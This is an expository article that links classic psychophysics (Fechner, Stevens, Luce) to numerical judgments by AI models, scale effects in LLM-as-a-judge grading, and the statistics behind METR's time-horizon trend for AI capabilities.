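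Luce assumes that sensations add, much as Fechner assumed that just noticeable differences are equal, but Luce's premises have the advantage of implying facts about matching that an experimenter can check. Part I of Steingrimsson and Luce's *Evaluating a Model of Global Psychophysical Judgments* tested properties that follow if one function describes summation and another describes ratio production. Part II examined the properties that imply that the two functions are the same. Later experiments on brightness, which presented a light to each eye instead of a tone to each ear, gave considerable support to a single function. Luce and Steingrimsson (2005) caution that each new kind of stimulus needs its own set of experiments.

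Once researchers had a measure of sensation that did not depend on the meaning of "twice", they could re-examine the shape of the psychophysical function, ψ. Steingrimsson and Luce reported in 2006 that a power function may not be the best description of ψ for every listener. Researchers nevertheless kept using magnitude estimation. Bernasconi and Seri cite a search by Diana Kornbrot that found 193 publications from 2000 to 2013 with "magnitude estimation" in the title. Only two of them fitted anything more general than Stevens' power law.

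## Numerical judgments by AI models, 2025 to 2026

In magnitude estimation, people remember their earlier answers, which affect their later ones. An AI model that gets every trial in a new conversation has no earlier answers to remember. Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding*, took advantage of this to run Stevens' task on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text.

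### Magnitude estimation with GPT-5.5

Yang and Chen represented data values from 1 to 100 in twelve kinds of image. In nine of them, the value set the length of a line, the area of a circle or a square, an angle, the steepness of a slope, the number of spikes on a shape, the density of a pattern of dots or lines, or the lightness of a grey square. In the other three, the value set a colour from a colour map, a palette that assigns colours to numbers.

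In each trial, the model received one image as the standard and gave it a number of its own choosing. It then received a second image of the same kind and gave it a number on the same scale, without a legend. There were 48 trials for each kind of image. Yang and Chen divided the model's second number by its first, did the same with the data values, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these ratios. They left the slopes out of this fit.

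| Kind of image | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Length, both areas, angle, line texture | 0.985 to 1.001 |
| Dot texture | 0.941 |
| Lightness of a grey square, number of spikes | About 0.88 |
| Three colour maps | −0.754 to −0.531 |

An exponent of 1 matches human judgments of length but not of area. With Stevens' exponent of 0.7 for area, doubling an area multiplies a person's number by 1.6, whereas GPT-5.5 roughly doubled its number. The wording of the task may explain this. Stevens asked how large things seemed. Yang and Chen asked for a number to represent the area and, for angles, a number "in degrees", and told the model to explain its reasoning before answering. A model that estimates a circle's radius in pixels and calculates the area will produce an exponent of 1. When people judged the physical quantity instead of their sensation of it, psychologists called this the stimulus error. The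 exponents near 1 are good evidence that GPT-5.5 can measure simple shapes, but weak evidence about anything resembling sensation magnitude.

Yang and Chen also improved the angle result by replacing the model's answer with 360 degrees minus that answer whenever this was closer to the truth. This is reasonable, since an angle can be measured in either direction, but it uses the correct answer to fix mistakes. The 0.88 for grey squares is not comparable with Stevens' 0.33 for brightness. Stevens' figure refers to physical light, while Yang and Chen varied lightness on a scale that colour scientists designed so that equal steps look about equal.

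GPT-5.5 is also only one model. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), people and five other models estimated what proportion of the squares in an image were black. The slope of the answers against the true proportion differed between people and models, and models that reason before answering came closer to people than models that do not.

### What the negative exponents hid

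Taken literally, a negative exponent means that the sensation shrinks as the stimulus grows. In Yang and Chen's experiment with grey squares, the sign depended on which end of the greys they had labelled 100. The squares were the same size in two conditions, but higher data values gave lighter squares in the first and darker squares in the second, which used a colour map called *Greys*. GPT-5.5 tended to give lighter squares larger numbers in both, so the exponent was about 0.88 in the first condition and −0.75 in the second.

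To find out what the model's numbers meant, Yang and Chen showed it the full set of colours from each map in a single conversation. For *Greys* it answered with numbers from 0 to 255, the levels that computers use to store greys, where 0 is black. For *jet*, a map that runs from blue through green and yellow to red, it answered with hue angles, which are positions on the colour wheel. Red is at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240, so the hue falls as the data value rises. A model that reported hue exactly would give roughly these numbers:

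| Data value | Colour in *jet* | Hue angle | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Dark blue | 240 | – |
| 12 | Blue | 240 | 0 |
| 50 | Green | 120 | −0.5 |
| 64 | Yellow | 60 | −2.8 |
| 95 | Red | 0 | Undefined |

The exponent that Yang and Chen fitted for *jet*, −0.53, describes only part of this. The fit also leaves out the red end of the map, because GPT-5.5 called the standard 0 in 15 of the 48 *jet* trials, and no ratio can be calculated from a standard of 0. A model reading hue would give red the number 0.

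The third map, *plasma*, runs from blue through purple and pink to orange and yellow. Its hue angles climb towards 360, restart at 0 at red, and then climb to about 60. The model's numbers therefore formed two groups, one high and one low. The colours kept their order round the wheel, but the fitted line sloped downwards because the low group belonged to the higher data values.

Stevens would not have expected a power function for the *jet* or *plasma* colormaps, because hue, like pitch, varies in quality rather than amount. Only the follow-up experiment revealed the mapping behind the fitted exponents.

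Yang and Chen did not compare different stimulus ranges, so their study cannot show whether the exponents are stable. Repeating it with a narrower range would not provide much evidence either. The model sees only two images in each new conversation, which protects the data from order effects but also keeps the model from knowing how wide the range is. This removes one of the main ways in which range could influence its answers.

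### When the model can see other trials

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on four tasks: estimating the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. Each task had three sessions with different but overlapping stimulus ranges, and the prompt included recent stimuli and the model's own answers. Some people also did the tasks for comparison.

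The models' answers were often drawn towards the middle of the range, as people's are. In the simplest equation that Ma and colleagues fitted, the answer is a weighted average:

answer = (1 − w) × stimulus + w × middle of the range

Suppose w is 0.2 and the true ratio of two lines is 0.4. The answer is 0.38 in a session whose middle is 0.3 and 0.44 in a session whose middle is 0.6. Within each session, the answers rise only 80% as fast as the true ratios.

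A sentence about the range could have a similar effect. When the prompt gave a false range for previous observations, the models' errors grew. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect when the stimulus was text instead of an image, so its answers could show little pull towards the middle. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgments, found larger effects on items about which the model was less certain.

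The largest change in an exponent comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), which asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how happy or unhappy it would feel to win or lose sums from 20p to £12. (This is Joseph Marks, not the psychologist who collected loudness exponents in 1974.) A second version asked them to imagine owning a stock whose price had moved by some percentage. Two models did both versions under three conditions.

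| What the model could see | Exponent for sums of money | Exponent for stock prices |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, in its own prompt | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| One outcome, plus its own earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All the outcomes at once | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The sums cover a 60-fold range, from 20p to £12. With an exponent of 0.18, the rating for £12 is about twice the rating for 20p, and with an exponent of 0.9 it is about 40 times as large. A model given only "£12" has nothing to compare it with, but a model given the whole list can rate the largest sum near 50 and the others in proportion, which is easy because the stimuli are already numbers.

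As with the models, people's ratings become more linear when they can compare the options. In the same gambling task, however, people rated gains and losses about equally, whereas eight of the nine main models rated gains more strongly. Marks and Vollberg do not take any of these ratings as evidence that models have feelings.

The result matters for GPT-5.5 because Yang and Chen always gave it a standard for comparison, and its exponents might have been quite different without one.

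### Grading text from 0 to 5, 10 or 100

Most numerical judgments that AI models now make are grades. Developers use language models to score essays, summaries and the answers of other models because human graders are slow and expensive. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice of scale affects the grades. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six test sets, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All graders could use fractions, so 3.5 on the first scale was equivalent to 7 on the second and 70 on the third.

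They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one grader is consistently harsher than another.

| Scale | Reliability of the human average | Reliability of the model average | Agreement between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
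| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The models agreed best with people on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on 0 to 10, but much of the drop may come from a few human graders. The reliability of the six men's scores fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on 0 to 10, while that of the six women's scores stayed at about 0.93. The men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751, and the women's only from 0.831 to 0.805.

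The best scale also depended on the task. Agreement was highest on a 0 to 10 scale for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and on a 0 to 100 scale for a test of how similar two sentences are. It is safer to conclude that the scale affects agreement than that 0 to 5 is best.

Comparing each model's scores across the three scales leaves out the human graders. If a model converted one fixed judgment into different units, its scores would agree almost perfectly. They nearly did for toxic comments, with an average agreement of 0.949. The average for MT-Bench was 0.740, and one small model, Mistral, had an agreement of only 0.479.

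Models also agreed with one another less than people did on open-ended material. The reliability of the models' average was 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on summaries, against 0.899 and 0.930 for people. The comparison slightly favors people, because their average came from twelve graders and the models' from six, and averaging more graders removes more noise. By the standard correction for the number of graders, twelve such models would have reached about 0.77 and 0.73, still well below the human figures.

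### Favourite numbers, minus signs and reversed scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues used only scales that start at zero and end on a round number. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tried thirteen scales, including −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini graded the same answers on each scale, and the researchers converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Of the converted scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 scale, though some would have differed that much if the model had graded the answers again on the same scale.

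The most revealing case was a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. On the 0 to 5 scale, GPT-5-mini had given the top score to 79% of the answers. On the new scale its favourite score was 7.0, which it gave to 58% of them. That looks like a high mark, but it converts to only 80 out of 100:

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8

People like round numbers too, but their rounding mostly cancels out in the averages. GPT-5-mini chose 7.0 so consistently that its rounding did not.

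Telling the model to give 7.2 to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 65% to 3% for mathematics, but only from 97% to 72% for open-ended chat. A likely reason is that a correct mathematical solution clearly deserves full marks, while the model must still judge whether a chat reply is excellent.

Stronger models' scores usually changed less when the response scale changed. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, about 13% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. However, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was steadier than the version four times as large.

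Negative numbers cause a different problem. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts on sixteen scales for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale moved the average score by about a tenth of the scale's range and put about 20% of the texts in a different category (low, middle or high), or between 29% and 40% for toxicity. On a scale from −5 to +5, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although 0 is the midpoint. A mildly toxic comment scored +2 is then 70% of the way up the scale and counts as highly toxic.

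People's ratings shift in a similar way. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment by Norbert Schwarz and others, in which respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. Detailed grading instructions did not help the models, which suggests that the problem comes from turning a judgment into a number rather than from a vague idea of toxicity.

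Reversing the scale should make no difference to a grader that follows the instructions. In a separate experiment from the laboratory that ran the GPT-5-mini study, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) told seven models that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. Each model also repeated the task on the original scale, to measure how often it disagreed with itself. On summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 90% of the time on a repeat but only 65% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86% and 82%. In 30 of the 35 combinations of model and test set, agreement was more than 2 percentage points lower after the reversal than on a repeat.

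People's answers also changed when Mertens and colleagues asked them to give larger numbers to darker rectangles. The remedy for the models was to average the scores from both directions, much as Stevens had hoped to cancel the errors of estimation and production by combining the two methods.

### Examples, neighbours and new versions

The examples in a prompt affect models' judgments as they affect people's. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) showed five models a sample answer with its score. When that score was from 1 to 4, three of the models tended to give the next answer a similar grade. A sample with the top score of 5 had a much weaker effect, and it generally brought the models' grades closest to those of human graders. Using Roman numerals instead of 1 to 5 changed 16% to 52% of the grades, depending on the model and the test set.

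An earlier grade can have the same kind of influence. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00, but 4.36 when the prompt included a lower earlier score. The researchers chose this example because the effect was strong. In two larger Llama models, the effect was weak or absent.

A model's judgment of an item can also depend on the other items in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, asked small models to grade 25 items at a time, then shuffled the same 2,000 items into different groups of 25. Between 11% and 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and short exam answers changed. Accuracy against human labels hardly changed, so checking overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Group averages of human observers can likewise hide individuals whose judgments are unstable.

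Luce compared each observer to an instrument with its own calibration, and the comparison suits models well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two models whose essay grades correlated equally well with human grades still differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A model's calibration can also change suddenly when its developer releases a new version, whereas a person's may drift over weeks. One such upgrade moved the grades by up to 13% of the scale. Averaging repeated grades from one model made them more stable but no more accurate.

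Researchers can inspect and alter the internal activity that produces a model's numerical judgments, which was never possible with human observers, so they can look for the logarithmic responses that MacKay had proposed. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) examined two language models, Llama and Mistral, and found logarithmic spacing of quantities in all 96 combinations of model, type of quantity and layer that it tested. But only Llama had a Weber fraction in the human range, and both models performed at chance when they compared times or distances. The logarithmic pattern was strongest in the later layers, which therefore most resembled Fechner's law, but altering those layers did not affect the models' comparisons of quantities. The early layers did seem to contribute.

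## Trends in AI scores and the scales they are plotted on, 2023 to 2026

In many AI tests, a program checks each answer and counts the correct ones, so no grader has to choose a number. Researchers still have to choose a scale for plotting the counts, and a trend can look steady on one scale and uneven on another.

### Steady progress on three scales

Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly start at 1 to 9 (10% correct) and double with each new version.

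| Version | Odds of success | Percentage correct | Gain in percentage points | Log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 10 | – | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 18 | 8 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 31 | 13 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 47 | 16 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 64 | 17 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3.56 | 78 | 14 | 0.55 |

The percentages form an S-curve, with gains that grow until the fifth version and then shrink as scores approach the 100% limit. The odds rise ever more steeply, while their logarithms rise by 0.30 with each version and so form a straight line. Researchers could therefore describe progress on the same answers as slowing, steady or accelerating, depending on which scale they use.

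Psychologists who design exams often work with log odds. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that AI researchers adopt their method, item response theory, which gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In its simplest form,

log odds of a correct answer = a × (ability − difficulty)

where a describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. On this equation, every version in the table gains the same amount of ability. But researchers never observe ability separately, so they could fit the same answers with a differently shaped S-curve and get abilities with different spacing.

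The format of the questions also affects the shape of the trend. If each question offers four options and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the six scores become about 33, 39, 48, 60, 73 and 84%. The steps in log odds now grow from 0.12 to 0.27, so steady progress looks like acceleration. Item response theory can correct for this, but only if the researcher includes a guessing term.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

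In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities were missing from small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Language models write answers in short pieces called tokens, and many tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right.

Suppose five models of increasing size get each token of a ten-token answer right 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of the time. If each model gets each token right independently of the others, the models get the whole answer right about 0.1, 0.6, 3, 11 and 35% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, the first two would each probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the larger models. Giving credit for each correct token would show a steady rise.

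All-or-nothing scores can still be valid. Someone dialling a ten-digit phone number needs all ten digits, so the abrupt curve describes the model's usefulness to that person quite well, but it is poor evidence that anything inside the model changed abruptly.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extended the argument from jumps to ordinary test scores. They start from the loss, L, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct next token. Researchers have found that the loss falls as a power function of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training the model. If an answer needs T tokens, then

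accuracy = e^(−L × T)

When the loss L is small, the error rate is about L × T, so halving the errors requires halving the loss. Under one well-known estimate of the power function, that takes about 90 times as much compute. Accuracy follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and several groups have found the same shape in real test scores.

This S-curve differs from the one in the table. If L × T shrinks by a constant factor with each version, and the first and last scores are still 10 and 78%, the four scores in between are 23, 39, 55 and 68%, compared with 18, 31, 47 and 64% in the table. The two curves differ by at most about 8 points. A score near 50% on a 100-question test has a standard error of 5 points, so six scores from such a test are weak evidence about which scale gives a straight line.

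### How METR calculates a time horizon

Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, and loss means little to people outside the field. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon, a scale with no upper limit and a familiar unit. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation.

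1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
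4. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step has a simple form when written in odds. If t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the slope,

odds of success = (h / t)^β

That is a power function, which plots as a straight line with slope −β on logarithmic axes. When a task is as long as the horizon h, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

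A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The system has an even chance of success at that length overall, but its chance on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

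METR's first analysis found that the frontier horizon, the longest that any system had reached, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) contains METR's latest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

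The update also included tasks that require judgment, on which progress was much weaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### Minutes, percentages and ability

METR's line and the table of doubling odds can describe the same progress. For example, if tasks last one hour and the slope β is 1, a model with a horizon of 6 minutes 40 seconds (a ninth of an hour) has odds of success of 1 to 9. If its horizon then doubles five times, its success rate rises from 10% to 18, 31, 47, 64 and 78%. The horizon can keep doubling, but the success rate levels off as it approaches 100%.

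Fogelson and colleagues plot METR's trend both ways and point out that the choice affects policy. Suppose a rich company's best model has a horizon of 128 hours and a poorer company's has 8 hours. With β at 1, the models succeed at 99% and 89% of one-hour tasks. Some years later, the horizons are 4,096 and 64 hours. The rich company's lead in horizon has grown from 16-fold to 64-fold, but its lead on one-hour tasks has shrunk from about 10 points to less than 2. The companies would converge for a buyer who only has one-hour tasks but move apart for one who wants to hand over ever longer projects. In Fogelson and colleagues' view, export controls on computer chips would delay a rival on the one-hour tasks and put it at a lasting disadvantage on the longer projects.

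METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They let difficulty follow any smooth rising curve, the same for every system. The curve came out close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps and look equal on METR's plot.

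Nguyen and Fithian compared the two versions by fitting each to part of the data and predicting the rest. The flexible curve did better on average on all 12 of their measures, mainly because it described models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes more accurately. The two versions are nearly the same for the strongest models.

They then plotted the ability of each system, which their equations estimate along with the difficulty of the tasks. Ability has no natural unit, so they chose two constants, u and v, to convert it into minutes:

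minutes = 2^(u + v × ability)

The converted abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's plot may therefore reflect ability better than it reflects human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the trend is exponential.

The conversion also separates growth in ability from the relation between human time and difficulty, while the plot combines them. If ability rises steadily with release date, the formula gives minutes that double at regular intervals, whatever the value of v. Halving v, however, would turn a doubling time of four months into one of eight. Passes and failures can show that progress is steady on the log-odds scale, but the doubling time also depends on v.

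### Changing the tasks

Researchers can test whether a trend depends on its scale by changing one part of the measurement and seeing whether the trend changes. The range of tasks is the obvious part to change first, because Poulton argued that the range of stimuli produced Stevens' exponents.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. Its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Over three years, time horizons would grow about 100-fold at the old rate and about 330-fold at the new one.

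The new doubling time is within the uncertainty range of the old one, but many tasks were in both sets, so the two should have agreed more closely than that range suggests. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The comparison cannot show whether task length caused the difference, because METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53. A cleaner test would calculate the doubling time twice from one set of results, once using the shorter tasks and once using the longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian's curve implies that the two doubling times should differ if most of the shorter tasks are between 2 and 30 minutes long.

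A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon. In later checks, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Most hardly changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, at which this model was unusually good. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, and often puts that uncertainty at a factor of two in either direction.

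METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. Part of the gap probably arises because the extrapolated values were converted from another index of AI ability rather than measured on METR's tasks. But the slower growth inside OpenAI suggests that the doubling time can also depend on the kind of work.

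### Changing the threshold and the scoring

METR also plots 80% horizons, and they follow a trend very similar to the 50% ones. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent, because both come from the same fitted curve for each system. If every system had the same slope β, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and the two trend lines would be parallel. The comparison is informative only to the extent that METR lets the slope vary between systems. A more direct check would group tasks into narrow bands of length and find where the observed success rate falls below 80%, without fitting a formula.

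The scoring method changes the results more. AI performance was substantially lower when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole than when programs checked whether it passed tests. Cutting every time horizon to a fifth would lower the trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if the gap between the two kinds of scores widened or narrowed as models improved. Researchers would have to score many generations of models both ways to find out.

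Open-ended work is hard to score consistently because a person or an AI model has to grade it, and AI graders' scores can shift with the response scale. As METR's tasks become longer and more open-ended, its results will depend more on graders and less on programs that check the work.

### Fitting a different curve

The logistic curve gives odd results for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR counted those failures as successes and recalculated, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its task results.

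A steep logistic curve gives failure on a very short task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also declines more slowly at the long end, where METR had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it, so it crosses 50% later. Without the failures, the slope β rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1, the 50% horizon falls, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than 2 hours. In psychophysics, too, answers at one end of the stimulus range can tilt a fitted line and change its value at the other end.

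METR tried about ten other methods of estimating time horizons, including a simple moving average and curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of method lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Giving every system the same slope best predicted results on new tasks, although METR's published horizons use a separate slope for each system.

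These changes barely affect the trend, though they are large for a single model. The horizon doubled nearly eight times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, and cutting the last value by 35% removes only about 0.6 of a doubling. The newest model's exact horizon is therefore much less certain than the overall growth, which was more than a hundredfold in three years.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set. The longest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimates that correcting for this would lower their horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction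 from 0 to 60%.

### Predicting new results

METR's evidence for exponential growth in AI time horizons was a straight line on logarithmic axes with R² = 0.98. A high correlation is weak evidence for the shape of a rising curve, and METR's points rise almost by definition because it fits the trend only to models that were at the frontier when they came out. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) showed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve fitted the same horizons. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

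The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison unfairly favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The squared error in minutes barely changes if a curve gives an early model a horizon of one minute instead of four seconds, a 15-fold difference, so it depends almost entirely on the few newest models. Stevens' exponents also depended on whether the curve was fitted to the answers or to their logarithms.

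Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might slow. They treat a model's ability as the contribution of its basic training multiplied by that of its training in step-by-step reasoning, which companies introduced in 2024. If each contribution follows an S-curve, the second can keep ability growing as the first levels off, and growth looks exponential until the last S-curve flattens. Under this account, continued exponential growth requires new breakthroughs.

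METR replies that it has seen no slowdown. An S-curve looks like an exponential until it bends, so small changes in the early data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling. These estimates are therefore unreliable, though a ceiling may still exist. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they were testing how fragile the forecasts were, not making a forecast.

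Data that neither side had used can distinguish between the curves. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's time-horizon estimates at the time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so an inflection in June implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 was already close to five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two months later. The single S-curve had already failed when Ge and colleagues published it. Their two-part model put the inflection for reasoning in June 2026, but the horizon was still doubling every few months in November.

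The exponential trend has also been used to make predictions. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, used it to forecast the frontier time horizon at the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth seemed to be speeding up, and gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had made the forecast look much too low, although the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

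| Doubling time | Period it came from | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 37 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 92 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the reported result is closest to the middle row. The match is rough, because METR had changed its tasks again and a "working week" is a round figure. Still, the prediction could easily have failed, and a continued exponential fit the result much better than an S-curve that had already started to flatten. The three forecasts differ by a factor of five depending on which years are used in the fit.

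### The case for general laws

METR's trend is one of several regularities in AI performance. Besides the power law for loss, Fogelson and colleagues cite the finding that in board games such as Hex, chess and Go, a program's Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players, rises by a constant amount each time compute is multiplied by a constant factor. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used item response theory to combine many AI tests into one index, which also rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Time horizons seem to grow as a power function of compute. These regularities come from different tasks, research groups and kinds of score, so one scoring format is unlikely to have produced them all.

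Elo is the logarithm of another measure of strength, the Bradley–Terry score. A player with twice the Bradley–Terry score of an opponent should beat that opponent twice as often as it loses, and 400 Elo points correspond to a tenfold difference in the score. If doubling the compute always adds 100 Elo points, Elo grows with the logarithm of compute, as sensation does in Fechner's law, while the Bradley–Terry score grows as compute to the power 0.83, as in Stevens' law. Both laws predict the same win rates, so game results cannot show which law, or which scale, is the right one.

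Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that could produce METR's trend without any special role for the scoring. Suppose that a long task consists of many independent steps, and that a model gets each one wrong with probability ε. The chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)^n, so the model has an even chance at

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

The horizon is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 steps at 0.5%. If the error rate falls as a power function of compute and compute grows exponentially, the horizon also grows exponentially.

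The mechanism also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, whatever the error rate. With a 1% chance of error at each step, for example, a model has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69. METR's fit for Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of a tenth, and the version with one slope for every system gives about a fifth.

Repeated attempts are clearer evidence against the mechanism. If tasks of the same length all had the same chance of success, a model would often pass some attempts at a task and fail others. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent and followed METR's formula, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so models consistently passed or consistently failed a task much more often than random slips would allow. Independent errors may explain part of the growth,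 but much of the fall in success on longer tasks must come from the kinds of task in the set.

### How far the comparison with Stevens goes

Neither METR nor Nguyen and Fithian compare time horizons with magnitude estimation, so the comparison is an inference. It holds best for pooling. METR's curve for a model's success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer, but on many individual tasks the rate is either 0 or 100%. The smooth curve comes from pooling the tasks, just as a straight line in psychophysics can come from averaging observers when no single observer's answers follow one. A different mixture of tasks would give a different slope β even if the model stayed the same.

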